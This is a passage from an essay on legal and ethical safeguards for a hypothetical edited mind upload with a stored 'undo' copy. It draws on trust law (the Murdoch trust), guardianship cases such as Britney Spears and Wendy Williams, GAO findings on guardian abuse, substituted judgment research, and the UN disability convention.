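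Several of the Act's exceptions would matter to Ines. It doesn't cover the power to appoint or remove a trustee, which is often the protector's main power, so the old dispute continues there. Health professionals who act in that capacity owe no duty under the Act unless the trust provides otherwise. A psychologist who certified that Ines's edit had gone wrong might therefore answer to a licensing board but not to her trust. Trustees and directors also have no duty to monitor each other unless the trust imposes one. If Ines's trust doesn't, each could assume that the other is watching over the copy.

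### The Murdoch family trust

Rupert Murdoch's attempt to rewrite his own family trust shows how much an irrevocable trust depends on the people around it. The trust controlled about 40% of the votes in Fox Corp. and News Corp. Fortune (2024) reports that Murdoch had agreed, as part of his divorce from his second wife, that his four oldest children would each have one vote after his death. By 2023 he wanted his son Lachlan to have sole control. *Inside the Murdochs Succession Drama* (Mahler and Rutenberg, 2025) reports that he and Lachlan worked in secret for months on a plan to amend the trust. His children James, Elisabeth and Prudence opposed it in a Nevada court.

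Although the trust was irrevocable, the probate commissioner, Edmund Gorman, decided in the summer of 2024 that Murdoch could change its terms if he acted in good faith and for the sole benefit of his heirs, Fortune reported. Murdoch argued that Lachlan's control would make all the heirs richer. In December Gorman recommended rejecting the plan. He found that father and son had acted in bad faith and called their effort a "carefully crafted charade", according to Fortune.

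The rest of his findings became public only in August 2026. Colliander (2026), in *Hemliga handlingarna avslöjar spelet bakom Murdochs tronskifte*, reports that Gorman also criticised the trustee, Cruden Financial Services of Reno, and the three managing directors who had approved the change, finding that they had abused their discretion and breached their duty of loyalty to the beneficiaries. The people with a legal duty to protect the children's interests had helped Murdoch, and the plan failed because three of the children fought it.

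Murdoch had lost in court, but nine months later the family settled and he got most of what he wanted for $3.3 billion. James, Elisabeth and Prudence each received about $1.1 billion and gave up their interests. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the old trust would dissolve and that a new one would put Lachlan in full control, while his two youngest sisters would share the money but have no say. TheWrap's *Murdochs Resolve Family Trust Succession Dispute, Ending Years-Long Legal Battle* adds that the arrangement runs through 2050.

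Like the edited Ines, Murdoch made a binding arrangement and later wanted something its terms prevented. But he had made his promise to a wife who bargained for it, and his children had votes and fortunes at stake, whereas Ines's promise is mainly to herself. An old friend who receives a small yearly payment would have far less reason than the children to spend years in court, and would cost far less to buy out. Only the stored Ines has as much at stake as the Murdoch children did, and a court could require her representative to get the court's approval before accepting any settlement.

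A lawsuit would also expose Ines's private life. The Nevada court at first sealed the entire Murdoch case and listed family members under pseudonyms such as "Doe 1". Colliander reports that in December 2025 the state's supreme court held that the judge should have considered redacting individual documents instead. Evidence about why Ines stopped loving her friends could eventually become public even if a court sealed the case at first.

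### Who can sue an idle trustee

Suppose the trustee receives the friend's letter, files it and does nothing. The edited Ines could sue, but she is glad the trustee ignored the letter. The earlier Ines is in storage and can't sue. The friend has the strongest motive to sue, but ordinarily has no right to unless Ines made the friend a beneficiary or gave them another role in the trust. Greenleaf Trust identifies the same gap in revival trusts, where no living beneficiary can hold the trustee to account.

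Thomas Simmons, a law professor, proposes a "cryo-trust" in *A Trust for Ted's Head* (2019), named after the frozen head of the baseball player Ted Williams. According to Gerry Beyer's review for Jotwell, the trust's purpose is to preserve and eventually revive the client, and it has no beneficiary in the usual sense. The trustee holds title to the body, can sue the cryonics company, and decides when medicine has advanced enough to attempt revival. A fiduciary called the "enforcer" is responsible for making the trustee carry out these duties. *A Will for Willa Cather* (Simmons, 2018) uses a similar trust to restrict access to a novelist's private letters, which is close to what Ines needs if she wants nobody to read her copy.

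A purpose trust would also help with *Saunders*, because the edited Ines would not have a beneficiary's right to end it. Not every state allows a purpose trust to last, and Simmons favours South Dakota and the Cayman Islands. But he is planning for a settlor who is legally dead, and a court might be less willing to enforce such a trust against a living settlor.

| Who might sue | Basis for the claim | Weakness in Ines's case |
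|---|---|---|
| The edited Ines | She is a beneficiary | She wants the trustee to do nothing |
| An old friend | Ines gave the friend a small interest | The edited Ines can buy the friend out |
| A representative of the stored Ines | Levenberg's comparison with an unconceived child | No court has accepted it |
| An enforcer | The trust names one, where the law allows it | The enforcer may be idle too |
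| The attorney general | The state enforces charitable trusts | Keeping one person's backup is not a charity |

Pet trust law offers a possible remedy when an enforcer does nothing. The Animal Legal & Historical Center (2014) reproduces a Mississippi statute that lets the settlor appoint someone to enforce a trust for an animal's care. Under the Uniform Trust Code's version, a court can appoint an enforcer if the settlor named nobody, and anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint or remove one. The law does not yet give the earlier Ines so clear a route to court, but a similar rule for saved minds would let any of her old friends ask a court to appoint or remove an enforcer, even if she had not named them.

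How Ines words the trustee's task will affect what an enforcer must prove to win. If the trustee "may restore the copy if it believes the edit was a mistake", the enforcer has to prove an abuse of discretion. The Murdoch children did that, but their case produced more than 3,000 pages of documents. If the trustee "must consult the earlier self within five days of a friend's sworn notice", the enforcer only has to show that five days passed after the notice without a consultation.

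The trustee's pay can also bias its decision. A trustee that earns a yearly storage fee loses income when it releases the copy. *Ensuring Your Second Life with Bitcoin* recommends paying a cryonics company a bounty for a successful revival, but a bounty on reversion would reward Ines's trustee for ending the edited self's life. A fixed fee for each consultation, whatever the trustee decides, would avoid both incentives.

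Even a diligent trustee with a diligent enforcer can do only what a trust allows. A trust can keep the copy from the edited Ines, pay for its storage and require a consultation. It can also support the earlier Ines if she is restored alongside the edited one. But reversion would stop a competent adult who objects, and a settlor can't give a trustee that power over another person by transferring property. If the edited Ines is the same person as the settlor, she can withdraw any consent she gave before the edit. Either way, the trustee would need some other legal authority over her, such as a court order placing her under a guardian's control.

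## Guardians and conservators: how control over an adult is granted and abused

When an adult can't manage alone, a court can put someone else in charge. American states call that person a guardian or a conservator. A trustee would need this kind of authority before reverting Ines against her will.

*Guardianships* (2010), an investigation by the Government Accountability Office for the US Senate, describes two forms of control. A guardian of the estate, also called a conservator, manages the adult's money. A guardian of the person makes the other decisions, such as where the adult lives. A court can appoint one guardian for both jobs. The adult, known as the ward, typically loses the right to sign contracts, vote, marry, divorce, sell a house or make medical decisions.

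A guardian of Ines's estate could stop paying to store her undo copy, or move it to another company, without claiming to judge her motives. Reversion is closer to medical treatment, so it would more naturally fall to a guardian of her person. But no medical treatment stops the patient and replaces her with an earlier version, so a court might reasonably decide that ordinary guardianship doesn't cover reversion.

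### From petition to release

Procedures vary by state. California uses the word "conservatorship" for both kinds of control over an adult. According to Brooklyn Law School's *"Toxic" Family Feud* (2021), any interested party there, usually a relative, can petition the court and explain why someone needs a conservator. A judge then decides whether the appointment would be in the person's best interest. In an emergency, the court can appoint a temporary conservator at once and hear fuller evidence later.

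That evidence is mostly about capacity, meaning whether the person can understand and make the relevant decisions, and judges rely heavily on doctors to assess it. According to GAO, most states require an appointed guardian to report on the ward's well-being and account for the money, but let each court decide how often. Only a court can release a living ward, even one who agreed to the arrangement and later changed her mind.

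A petition against Ines ought to fail, because she has work, pays her bills and can explain clearly why she didn't answer her friend's letter. But a court may accept grounds that have little to do with a person's ability to reason, as a California court did in the best-known American case.

### Britney Spears, 2008 to 2021

On January 31, 2008, the singer Britney Spears entered a Los Angeles hospital on an involuntary psychiatric hold, her second in 30 days. The next day her father, James Spears, obtained temporary control of both her person and her estate, according to a timeline by the Contra Costa County Bar Association. She wanted to end the conservatorship and hired a lawyer, but a judge assigned her a different one (HeinOnline, 2021). On February 4, the court found that she lacked the capacity to retain a lawyer herself, according to the bar association's timeline. A person found to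 lack that capacity has to contest the finding through a lawyer someone else chose for her.

In October 2008 Commissioner Reva Goetz extended Spears's conservatorship indefinitely. Her reasons, as Brooklyn Law School quotes them, were the "complexity of financial and business entities" and Spears's "being susceptible to undue influence". Neither reason implies that Spears couldn't think. Someone who wanted control of Ines could give both reasons too. Her affairs will be complicated if she runs on rented machines in three states, and her old friends could describe the edit as the most extreme undue influence she has ever been under.

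Spears kept working under the conservatorship, releasing albums, judging *The X Factor* and performing for years in Las Vegas. Her income supported many people. Her father, James Spears, stated in a declaration reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Britney Spears' dad requests pop star to pay nearly $2 million* that he was authorised to receive $16,000 a month as conservator, plus $2,000 for an office. California law lets conservators charge for their work, subject to a judge's review, so the salary was not improper in itself. But her later lawyer, Mathew Rosengart, pointed out in a filing quoted by Business Insider that his salary was $2,000 a month more than he allotted to his daughter.

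He also took a share of her earnings. Fox Business' *Who is on Britney Spears' payroll?*, citing The New York Times, reports that he received 1.5% of gross ticket and merchandise sales from her Las Vegas shows and 2.95% of a 2011 tour, which together came to at least about $2.6 million.

Britney Spears was asked to pay for lawyers on every side of her conservatorship. Her father asked her estate for nearly $2 million in legal costs. Her court-appointed lawyer, Samuel Ingham, whom she had not chosen, charged $521,070 for October 2019 to February 2021, or roughly $30,000 a month, according to *Britney Spears conservatorship*, a breakdown of the bills. CBS News' *Britney Spears files objection to paying $663,000 of her mother's legal fees* reports that after the conservatorship ended, her mother sought another $663,000 for lawyers who had worked to remove her father, and Spears objected.

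In 2018 the estate's other conservator, the lawyer Andrew Wallet, asked the court to raise his pay. In his petition, he said that Spears's "increased well-being" had greatly accelerated her business activities, and that the court should view the estate as more of a "hybrid business model". This does not sound like a description of someone who needed a conservator. Her recovery should have prompted somebody to ask whether she still did, but Wallet used it to argue for higher pay.

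### The testimony and the defence

For most of this time, outsiders had little information. In 2016 the Las Vegas Sun reported that friends and former associates saw the conservatorship as "not a cage but a protective bubble". Spears had spoken to the judge before, but always in a cleared courtroom with the transcript sealed. On June 23, 2021, she appeared in open court for the first time in 13 years, according to DW's *Britney Spears asks judge to end her conservatorship* (2021).

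Britney Spears spoke to the court by phone for a little more than 20 minutes, and Mossburg's *Read the full transcript of Britney Spears’ court hearing statement* reproduces her words. She said her managers had threatened to sue her if she refused a 2018 tour. She said that after she turned down a new Las Vegas show, a therapist switched her from her usual medication to lithium, which made her feel drunk, and six nurses kept her from driving anywhere for a month. She described a $60,000-a-month programme where she had to attend sessions ten hours a day, seven days a week, or lose visits from her children and boyfriend. She said she wanted another baby but her "team" wouldn't let her see a doctor to remove her contraceptive device. She also said she had lied when she told the world she was happy.

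Spears made these allegations from prepared notes, and nobody cross-examined her. Her father's lawyers called them "untested" in an August 2021 filing. They said that Jodi Montgomery, the professional who replaced him as conservator of the person in 2019, had for years been responsible for medical and personal matters. They also said that he had served without blemish and that there were "no grounds whatsoever" for removing him from control of the money. Dalton (2021), in *Britney Spears’ father says ‘no grounds’ for his removal*, also reports the father's account of a phone call in which a distraught Montgomery told him that Spears was not taking her medication properly and refused to see some of her doctors. Montgomery confirmed that she had been worried, but said he had misrepresented the call and that his continued role was harming his daughter's mental health.

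The defence is somewhat persuasive about who was responsible for what. It is less persuasive about whether the conservatorship was still needed, and in September James Spears himself asked the judge to end it. On September 29 Judge Brenda Penny suspended him, calling the situation "untenable" and saying it reflected a "toxic environment", as Fortune (2021) reports. Her remarks did not establish whether anyone had forced Britney Spears to take lithium or keep a contraceptive device. The conservatorship ended that November.

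Spears had been objecting since at least 2014, according to court documents cited by Brooklyn Law School. Judge Penny allowed her to hire Rosengart as her lawyer in July 2021, and the conservatorship ended about four months later. By then she also had the support of a crowd outside the courthouse, and her father had changed sides. An ordinary ward has neither of these advantages and is unlikely to get such a lawyer.

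### Twenty bad cases and an unknown total

More is known about celebrity cases than most because reporters read the filings. GAO examined 20 closed cases involving other people, from 15 states and the District of Columbia, in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Losses averaged about $34,000 a victim but varied widely. In Colorado, the niece of a 101-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease said an accountant had taken $2 million from the estate. A court ordered him to repay more than $2.5 million, but by June 2010 he had paid $4,366.

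Courts failed to screen the guardian properly in six of the 20 cases. A Missouri court put an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's in the care of a taxi driver who had a conviction for armed robbery. The driver embezzled over $640,000 and kept the man in a filthy basement. In 12 cases, courts failed to supervise guardians after appointing them. One Colorado conservator filed no interim financial reports for three years, and the court's examiners told the family that they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with it.

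A Kansas social worker was guardian, therapist and landlord to the same woman, so he could pay himself from her money for "therapy" that a federal court found was sexual abuse. He never filed the accounts the law required. The abuse was discovered because children on a school bus saw residents of his group home working naked on his farm. The judge who sentenced his wife was convinced that the home would still have been open if the children had not seen them.

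The investigators also invented two applicants for certification as guardians, one with bad credit and one using a dead person's Social Security number. Both succeeded in all four states where they applied. The test was a little unfair, since GAO had chosen states that required neither fingerprint checks nor lengthy training, but it is still surprising that nobody noticed the Social Security number belonged to a dead person.

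These cases don't show how common abuse is. GAO chose ones that had already ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so they help explain how abuse happens but can't be used to estimate its frequency. The investigators also found hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia, but warned that allegations aren't proof. They couldn't calculate a rate because many courts didn't know how many guardianships they were supervising. In a later report, which Gurnon covers in *If Your Parent Has a Guardian, Be On Guard*, GAO still called the national extent of abuse "unknown". The National Center for State Courts' *Red Flags* adds that no scientific studies had established which warning signs detect abuse, so monitors use lists that experts have compiled from experience.

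Many guardians do their jobs well, as GAO acknowledges. When no relative has legal authority to help, a guardian can pay the rent, agree to an operation or recognise a swindler on behalf of someone with advanced dementia who can no longer do so. These cases seldom make the news. A fair comparison would need figures for how much these people would have lost without a guardian, and nobody has them.

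### Wendy Williams in 2026

The case of the former talk show host Wendy Williams is harder to judge than Spears's, because it is ongoing and the medical evidence conflicts. A New York court placed Williams under guardianship in May 2022 and appointed Sabrina Morrissey her guardian, according to NewsNation's *Wendy Williams does not have frontotemporal dementia*. Doctors diagnosed her with frontotemporal dementia and primary progressive aphasia (a progressive loss of language) a year later, Michigan Public reported. By those dates, the diagnosis can't have been the original reason for the guardianship, though many news stories treat it as the reason.

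Morrissey has used her position in ways that look protective. In 2024 she tried to stop Lifetime from showing a documentary about Williams, arguing that Williams could not have consented to the filming. Fortune (2024) reported that an appellate judge let it air because blocking it would have violated the First Amendment. Morrissey settled the lawsuit in July 2026 (Paul, 2026, *Wendy Williams' Guardian Settles Legal Battle Over Documentary*). If Williams was too ill to consent, she needed someone else to bring that case for her.

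The diagnosis is now in dispute. After tests in 2025, a source told People magazine that doctors had confirmed it, HOLA! reported. A neurologist hired by Williams's own lawyers then reportedly found no frontotemporal dementia. In December 2025 one of those lawyers, Joe Tacopina, blamed her earlier condition on alcohol and predicted that she would be free of the guardianship by the end of the year, according to Extra's *Wendy Williams’ Attorney Says Guardianship Will Be Over by Year’s End* (2025).

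*Wendy Williams Spotted on Rare Public Outing, Pleads for Release From Conservatorship* (Nelson, 2026) reports that Williams said "I want out" while in public in New York in August 2026. She was still under guardianship in late November. That Grape Juice's *Wendy Williams BLOCKED From Thanksgiving Family Visit as Guardianship Battle Intensifies* (2026) reports Tacopina's claims that Morrissey had refused to let her visit her family in Miami, that Morrissey holds her identity documents, and that the court had cancelled a November 6 conference without setting a new date. Morrissey had not publicly responded. Because nearly all of the recent detail comes from Williams's lawyer, it is too early to say whether she has recovered and the court is neglecting her case, or she is still sick and the court is protecting her. Even if she is still sick, a year is a long time to leave that question open.

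### A guardian who could revert Ines

Suppose a court appoints a guardian for the edited Ines and gives him the power to revert her. The guardian is honest by ordinary standards. He draws a monthly fee from her estate, like James Spears, and a small percentage of what she earns.

Ines's guardian now has a financial interest in which version of her exists. If the edited version earns more, he will find reasons not to restore the undo copy, however badly her old friends need her. If she turns down work, he can mention that her refusal worries him. Spears said her team told her she couldn't go to Maui unless she attended therapy twice a week. Ines's guardian could threaten to end her life and would never need to carry out the threat. Paying him only a fixed fee for each consultation, as the trustee is paid, would remove most of his financial interest.

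The edited Ines will certainly object to reversion, and an objection can be treated as a symptom. Spears said that soon after she refused one dance move in rehearsal, her therapist heard that she was uncooperative and off her medication. Her account is untested, but her father's own filing cited her refusal to see doctors as evidence that she was unwell. Refusal can be evidence of illness, because people in a manic or psychotic episode often do refuse treatment. But Ines's refusal would be almost worthless as evidence, since she would refuse even if the edit had gone well. Her guardian could still read it as a symptom and, if she agreed out of fear, read that as insight into her condition. Before he speaks to her, the court should make him write down what she could say or do that would persuade him she was well. If he can't think of anything, he shouldn't assess her.

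The guardian's annual report would also be hard to verify. An auditor can check a guardian's spending against bank statements, although the courts in GAO's cases often failed to do even that. A consultation with the earlier Ines produces no such outside record. The guardian could truthfully report that he woke her in March and that she asked to be restored, but leave out the six earlier runs in which she said no. A log kept by secure hardware would expose this rewinding if the court had someone who could read it. A guardian could also conceal what Ines wrote before the edit. In one of GAO's cases, a professional guardian in Washington state hid a man's will from the court and filed motions contrary to his written wishes, generating $20,000 in legal fees for herself. She was still guardian to 86 people at the time of GAO's report. Ines should file her instructions with the court and send copies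 to several friends before the edit, so that no guardian has the only copy.

The burden of proof may matter most. When Spears sought release, California's statute did not say who had to prove what, and courts had disagreed about the standard. Brooklyn Law School argued that in practice she had to prove she could look after herself and her money, after other people had done both for more than a decade. A long conservatorship leaves the ward with little recent evidence of independence.

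To get rid of the guardian, Ines would have to prove that her edit was not a mistake. She can say that she is happy, but the edit may have made her say so. She can point to her work and her new friends, but the guardian can reply that the earlier Ines would have given them all up to answer one letter. The evidence could stay evenly balanced for decades, and whoever had the burden of proof would lose every year. That burden should fall on the person who wants to end a life. Her old friends would then lose some cases in which the edit really was a mistake, and the earlier Ines would stay in storage. That is a serious drawback, but another year in storage would leave her no worse off, and the friends could come back with better evidence.

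### Reforms since 2017

In 2017 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, approved the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act. The act applies only in states that adopt it. Under it, a court can appoint a guardian only on clear and convincing evidence, and only if nothing less restrictive would meet the person's needs. If a ward later presents enough evidence to make a basic case for release, the court must end the guardianship unless someone proves that the grounds for it still exist. The ward, or anyone interested in the ward's welfare, can also bring a grievance about the guardian to the court.

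In 2021, California passed Assembly Bill 1194, which requires courts to accept the lawyer a conservatee prefers, even if her capacity is in doubt, unless the lawyer has a conflict of interest or can't represent her vigorously. Assembly Bill 1663, passed in 2022, encouraged courts to use less restrictive alternatives. A California court must now end a conservatorship unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the person still meets the criteria and that no less restrictive alternative would protect her.

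Under these rules, Spears could have named her own lawyer in 2008, and from then on the people who wanted to keep control of her would have had to justify it. The rules would also help Ines, because a requirement to try less restrictive measures should mean that a guardian has to offer the friend practical help, ask the edited Ines to reconsider, and consult the earlier Ines before anybody mentions reversion.

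The reforms do less about money and monitoring. A professional guardian still has to be paid, usually by the ward. Grievances help only if somebody reads them, and NAELA, an association of elder law attorneys, notes that courts with limited resources may be reluctant to invest in unproven monitoring methods. A rule about evidence makes it harder to win a case on one doctor's word alone, but it can't stop that doctor from treating a refusal as a symptom.

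All of these protections also depend on the ward being there to use them. After 13 years, Spears was still there to ask a judge to end her conservatorship. If a guardian reverts Ines, the person with the best reason to appeal stops running, and the earlier Ines is unlikely to appeal on her behalf, having just got her old life back. A court would therefore have to hear the appeal before the reversion, with the edited Ines represented by a lawyer she had chosen, and order the guardian to save her current state in case the judges are wrong.

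## Whose judgment decides: substituted judgment and supported decision-making

A guardian, trustee or panel with the power to restore Ines would still need a rule for deciding whether to use it. Law and medicine offer three. Under the best interests standard, the custodian does what is best for Ines. Under substituted judgment, the custodian does what Ines would choose if she could. Under supported decision-making, Ines decides for herself, and the custodian helps her understand the choice and carry it out.

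### Where the standards come from

English judges used best interests to decide how doctors could treat adults who couldn't consent. According to *Selecting Treatment Options and Choosing Between them*, the court in *Re F* borrowed a test from negligence law, roughly whether a responsible body of doctors would approve. The patient's opinion counted for little. *Freedom isn't free* explains that the Mental Capacity Act 2005 changed this by making the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values part of the assessment. The Act doesn't rank them, so a custodian couldn't use it to decide whether Ines's old attachment matters more than her present indifference.

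American courts made substituted judgment prominent in medicine. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court let the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, who was permanently unconscious, decide with her family whether she would have wanted to stay on a ventilator. This standard can conflict with a patient's best interests. A doctor following it would not give a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient who had always refused them for religious reasons, even if her health required one.

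Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019) rank the evidence that someone making a substituted judgment should use in *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities*. A written advance directive comes first, followed by treatment preferences the patient expressed while competent, and then the patient's values. Medical best interests come last, for emergencies in which nobody knows anything about the patient.

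The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, established supported decision-making in international law. Under Article 12, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and governments must give them access to support in using it.

### How well people guess

Substituted judgment depends on somebody knowing what the patient would have wanted. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies that tested this. Researchers asked patients whether they would want certain treatments in imagined situations, then asked each patient's surrogate, usually a relative, to predict the answers. Across 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment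 preferences with them.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* points out that nobody can find out what patients want once they are incapacitated, so researchers in these studies had to compare surrogates' predictions with what people said about imagined illnesses. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment to keep the patient alive. Someone who is good at predicting whether Ines would want a ventilator may be unable to predict whether she would want her old feelings back.

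A high accuracy rate can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so always answering "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Across all four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was poor in each.

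Later research gives a similar average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median agreement of 71% in studies of imagined cognitive impairment, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. One of those studies, with 50 pairs, found that surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand, but *I Wish I Knew* cites evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know.

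People may misjudge what others would want partly because they assume others are like them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships about end-of-life treatment. The participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they would themselves. An old friend of Ines's who would hate to lose her own attachments might therefore be sure that Ines would hate to lose hers.

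*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares this line of study to *The Newlywed Game*, a television quiz about how well couples know each other, and argues that it distracts from how surrogates actually decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* asked 26 experienced surrogates about software that would predict patients' wishes. Twenty-one liked the idea, and the other five said they wouldn't use it because they decided according to the patient's best interests.

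An early version of such software exists. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want to be resuscitated after a cardiac arrest. The predictions were right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than those of the people's own partners. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) want to go further and train a language model on a patient's own writing and records. They call the result a "digital psychological twin", but its predictions would still be guesses about what the patient wants.

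### Article 12 and its critics

Supported decision-making avoids guessing wherever the person can still express a wish. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives its most ambitious defence in *General comment No. 1* (2014), which interprets Article 12. The Committee distinguishes legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights, from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions. It says poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity.

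This rules out the usual grounds for appointing a guardian. A government may not remove someone's legal capacity because of a diagnosis, a decision with bad consequences, or a failed test of understanding. The Committee objects to such tests because governments apply them in a discriminatory way to people with disabilities, and because they rest on the assumption that what goes on inside someone's mind can be accurately assessed.

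The Committee wants governments to abolish substitute decision-making and provide support instead. Support might mean plain language, an interpreter or a trusted friend, and the person can refuse it or end it at any time. If serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of deciding what is best for that person. The Committee also defends the right to take risks and make mistakes.

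The Committee originally defined substitute decision-making as a regime that removed a person's legal capacity, allowed someone else to appoint the decision-maker, and based decisions on the person's objective best interests. In 2018 the Committee changed the "and" to "or". Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *CRPD corrections and updates* points out that any one of these features is now enough, so the definition covers many more legal systems.

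The change would matter to Ines if the convention covered her, but it applies to people with disabilities, and losing an attachment is not obviously a disability. Suppose she chose her custodian before the edit and told him to follow her earlier wishes, regardless of what he thought was good for her. He might not count as a substitute decision-maker under the original wording, but he would under the corrected wording, because reverting her over her objection would remove her legal capacity for at least that decision.

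Many psychiatrists think the Committee has gone too far. In an editorial in *World Psychiatry* (2019), Paul Appelbaum wrote that its interpretation of the convention would forbid compulsory treatment of people with psychosis who refuse to eat because they think their food is poisoned, and would leave a person with mania free to spend the family's savings. He wanted governments to amend the convention and, until then, to ignore it where it interfered with a common-sense approach to protecting people. The World Psychiatric Association, which publishes the journal, has also asked the Committee to reconsider. ENUSP (2019), a European network of users and survivors of psychiatry, replied that the editorial amounted to an official call to ignore international law and their hard-won rights.

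In the same issue, George Szmukler summarises criticisms by the legal scholar John Dawson. Dawson says the Committee gives too little guidance on what to do when rights conflict, such as the right to decide for oneself and the right to life. He also argues that limiting someone's legal capacity in one area doesn't necessarily deny their basic rights. For example, blind people may not drive, because driving safely requires sight.

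Szmukler, a psychiatrist, looks for a compromise in the phrase "will and preferences". He suggests that a person's will consists of their deep and lasting values, while a preference is what they want at the moment. If the two conflict and support doesn't help, doctors might be justified in following the will. Defenders of the Committee reply that this lets outsiders override what someone plainly says by claiming to know what that person really wants. They have reason to worry, since psychiatrists have managed people with disabilities on the state's behalf for generations.

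The distinction between a person's will and a passing preference works better for a week of mania than for Ines. Two years after the edit, her indifference to her old friends is as settled as her attachment to them used to be, so she has had two wills, one after the other.

Courts and governments have mostly kept some form of substitute decision-making. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a Finnish arrangement that prevented a man with an intellectual disability from living where he wanted. Ireland ratified the convention in 2018 but reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making with safeguards. Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, thinks English law should give more weight to will and preferences but rejects the idea that it can or should abolish all substitute decisions. The Committee has not changed its position, and in 2025 it cited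 the same general comment in its recommendations to North Korea about guardianship (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

### Evidence that support works

There is little research on the results of supported decision-making. The closest large body of evidence is on psychiatric advance directives, in which people write down how they want doctors to treat them in a future crisis. Scholten and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 469 participants, in which 61% of those who had help completed a directive, compared with 3% of those who didn't. In another study, staff consulted directives during 90 crises, and on average the care matched 67% of the instructions.

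The benefits to patients are less clear. In a British trial of joint crisis plans, 71% of people interviewed soon after making a plan felt more in control of their mental health problem, but only 56% did after 15 months. Another study found no general improvement after a year in how much say people felt they had in their treatment. Scholten and colleagues suggest that staff may have failed to read or respect the directives.

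Simple help can also improve people's ability to consent, though researchers have mostly tested this with volunteers for medical studies. None of these findings shows whether people do better with supporters than similar people do with guardians. Mahomed, Stein and Patel (2018), in *Involuntary mental health treatment in the era of the United Nations Convention*, report that people still disagree about whether supported decision-making is feasible in mental health care.

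### Waking the earlier Ines to ask her

Earp and colleagues explain that nobody can fully check a substituted judgment, because the patient can't answer and may die without recovering. Even a patient who recovers may answer differently than they would have before the illness.

Hanson notes in *The Age of Em* that people could consult archived minds or close copies. When the friend's letter arrives, Ines's custodian could use the undo copy to consult the earlier Ines. But he needs to know which question he is asking. He could ask whether she expected the edit to leave her indifferent to a friend in serious trouble, whether she would make the same edit again knowing what has happened, or whether she wants her life back.

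She might say that she hadn't expected it, that she would do it again because missing her friends every day was unbearable, and that she very much wants to live. A custodian would conclude that she wanted the edit reversed if they asked only whether she wants to live, but that she approved of it if they asked only whether she would do it again.

The earlier Ines made the copy just before the edit, so when she wakes she thinks the edit is still to come. The custodian must first tell her that it happened two years ago and that she is the copy. If he let her think it was still the day of the edit and asked about the letter as a hypothetical, he would be deceiving her about whether she has a future. She would also be answering the same kind of imaginary question that limits the surrogate studies. He might be tempted to do this anyway, since she would then have no obvious stake in her answer.

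Before showing the earlier Ines the letter, he should ask what would make her regard the edit as a mistake, and record her answer. Otherwise her distress about the letter may determine how she judges the edit. Along with the letter, she should hear about the edited Ines's work and new friends, and read the edited Ines's own account of why she refuses reversion. She also needs to know whether anyone else is helping the friend. If someone is, or if she could help by running beside the edited Ines for a month, she may not want a reversion.

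Whoever asks the questions could change her answer by how they word them. She might respond differently to "Your friend is in trouble and the woman with your name won't write back" than to "You have been happy for two years. Should we stop you?" Critics of preference-predicting software worry that language models respond differently to polite or sophisticated wording, and Earp and colleagues reply that framing affects people too.

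Ines could write the main questions herself before the edit. When the time comes, the edited Ines and the friend could each add a page, and someone with no stake in the outcome could read everything aloud. The custodian could also wake two copies and word the questions differently for each, to see whether the wording affects the answers. That would mean waking two people. To guard against rewinding, he should fix the number of runs in advance and disclose every answer.

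The earlier Ines may ask for reversion just to stay alive. The Committee treats fear, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence, and a copy who expects deletion if she gives the wrong answer has good reason to be afraid. The custodian can reduce this pressure by promising, before he asks anything, that her answer won't affect what happens to her. For example, he could save her as she is at the end of the conversation and pay for her storage from a fund that Ines set up before the edit.

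She would still have her old attachment, but she would no longer have to argue for reversion to avoid being deleted.

After the consultation, the woken Ines has an hour of memories that the stored copy lacks. Deleting her would destroy the only version of Ines who has thought about this letter. Saving her costs more, and the custodian would have to choose which copy to wake for any second consultation. The original would have to hear the whole story from the beginning, and the saved one might resent having been put back into storage.

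The woken Ines might also refuse to stop, as a copy woken for a storage test might. If Ines agreed before the edit to a one-hour limit, the custodian must again choose between an earlier promise and a present refusal. If he holds her to the promise because Ines made it with a clear mind, he will find it harder to explain why the edited Ines need not keep an agreement to be reverted. If he lets the woken Ines stay because she objects now, he will find it harder to justify reverting the edited Ines over her objection. He could argue that stopping after an hour, as promised, is a smaller loss than ending a two-year life, but he would then be comparing how much each of them would lose, and he would have to say so openly.

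Instead of waking anybody, the custodian could use a predictor trained on Ines's letters and diaries, which would have no life to get back. But if it did no better than the Swiss software, it would be wrong about three times in ten, and it might miss the unusual feelings that made Ines want the edit. It might be good enough for minor decisions, such as which of her old friends should hear about a change of storage company.

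### When the edited Ines says no

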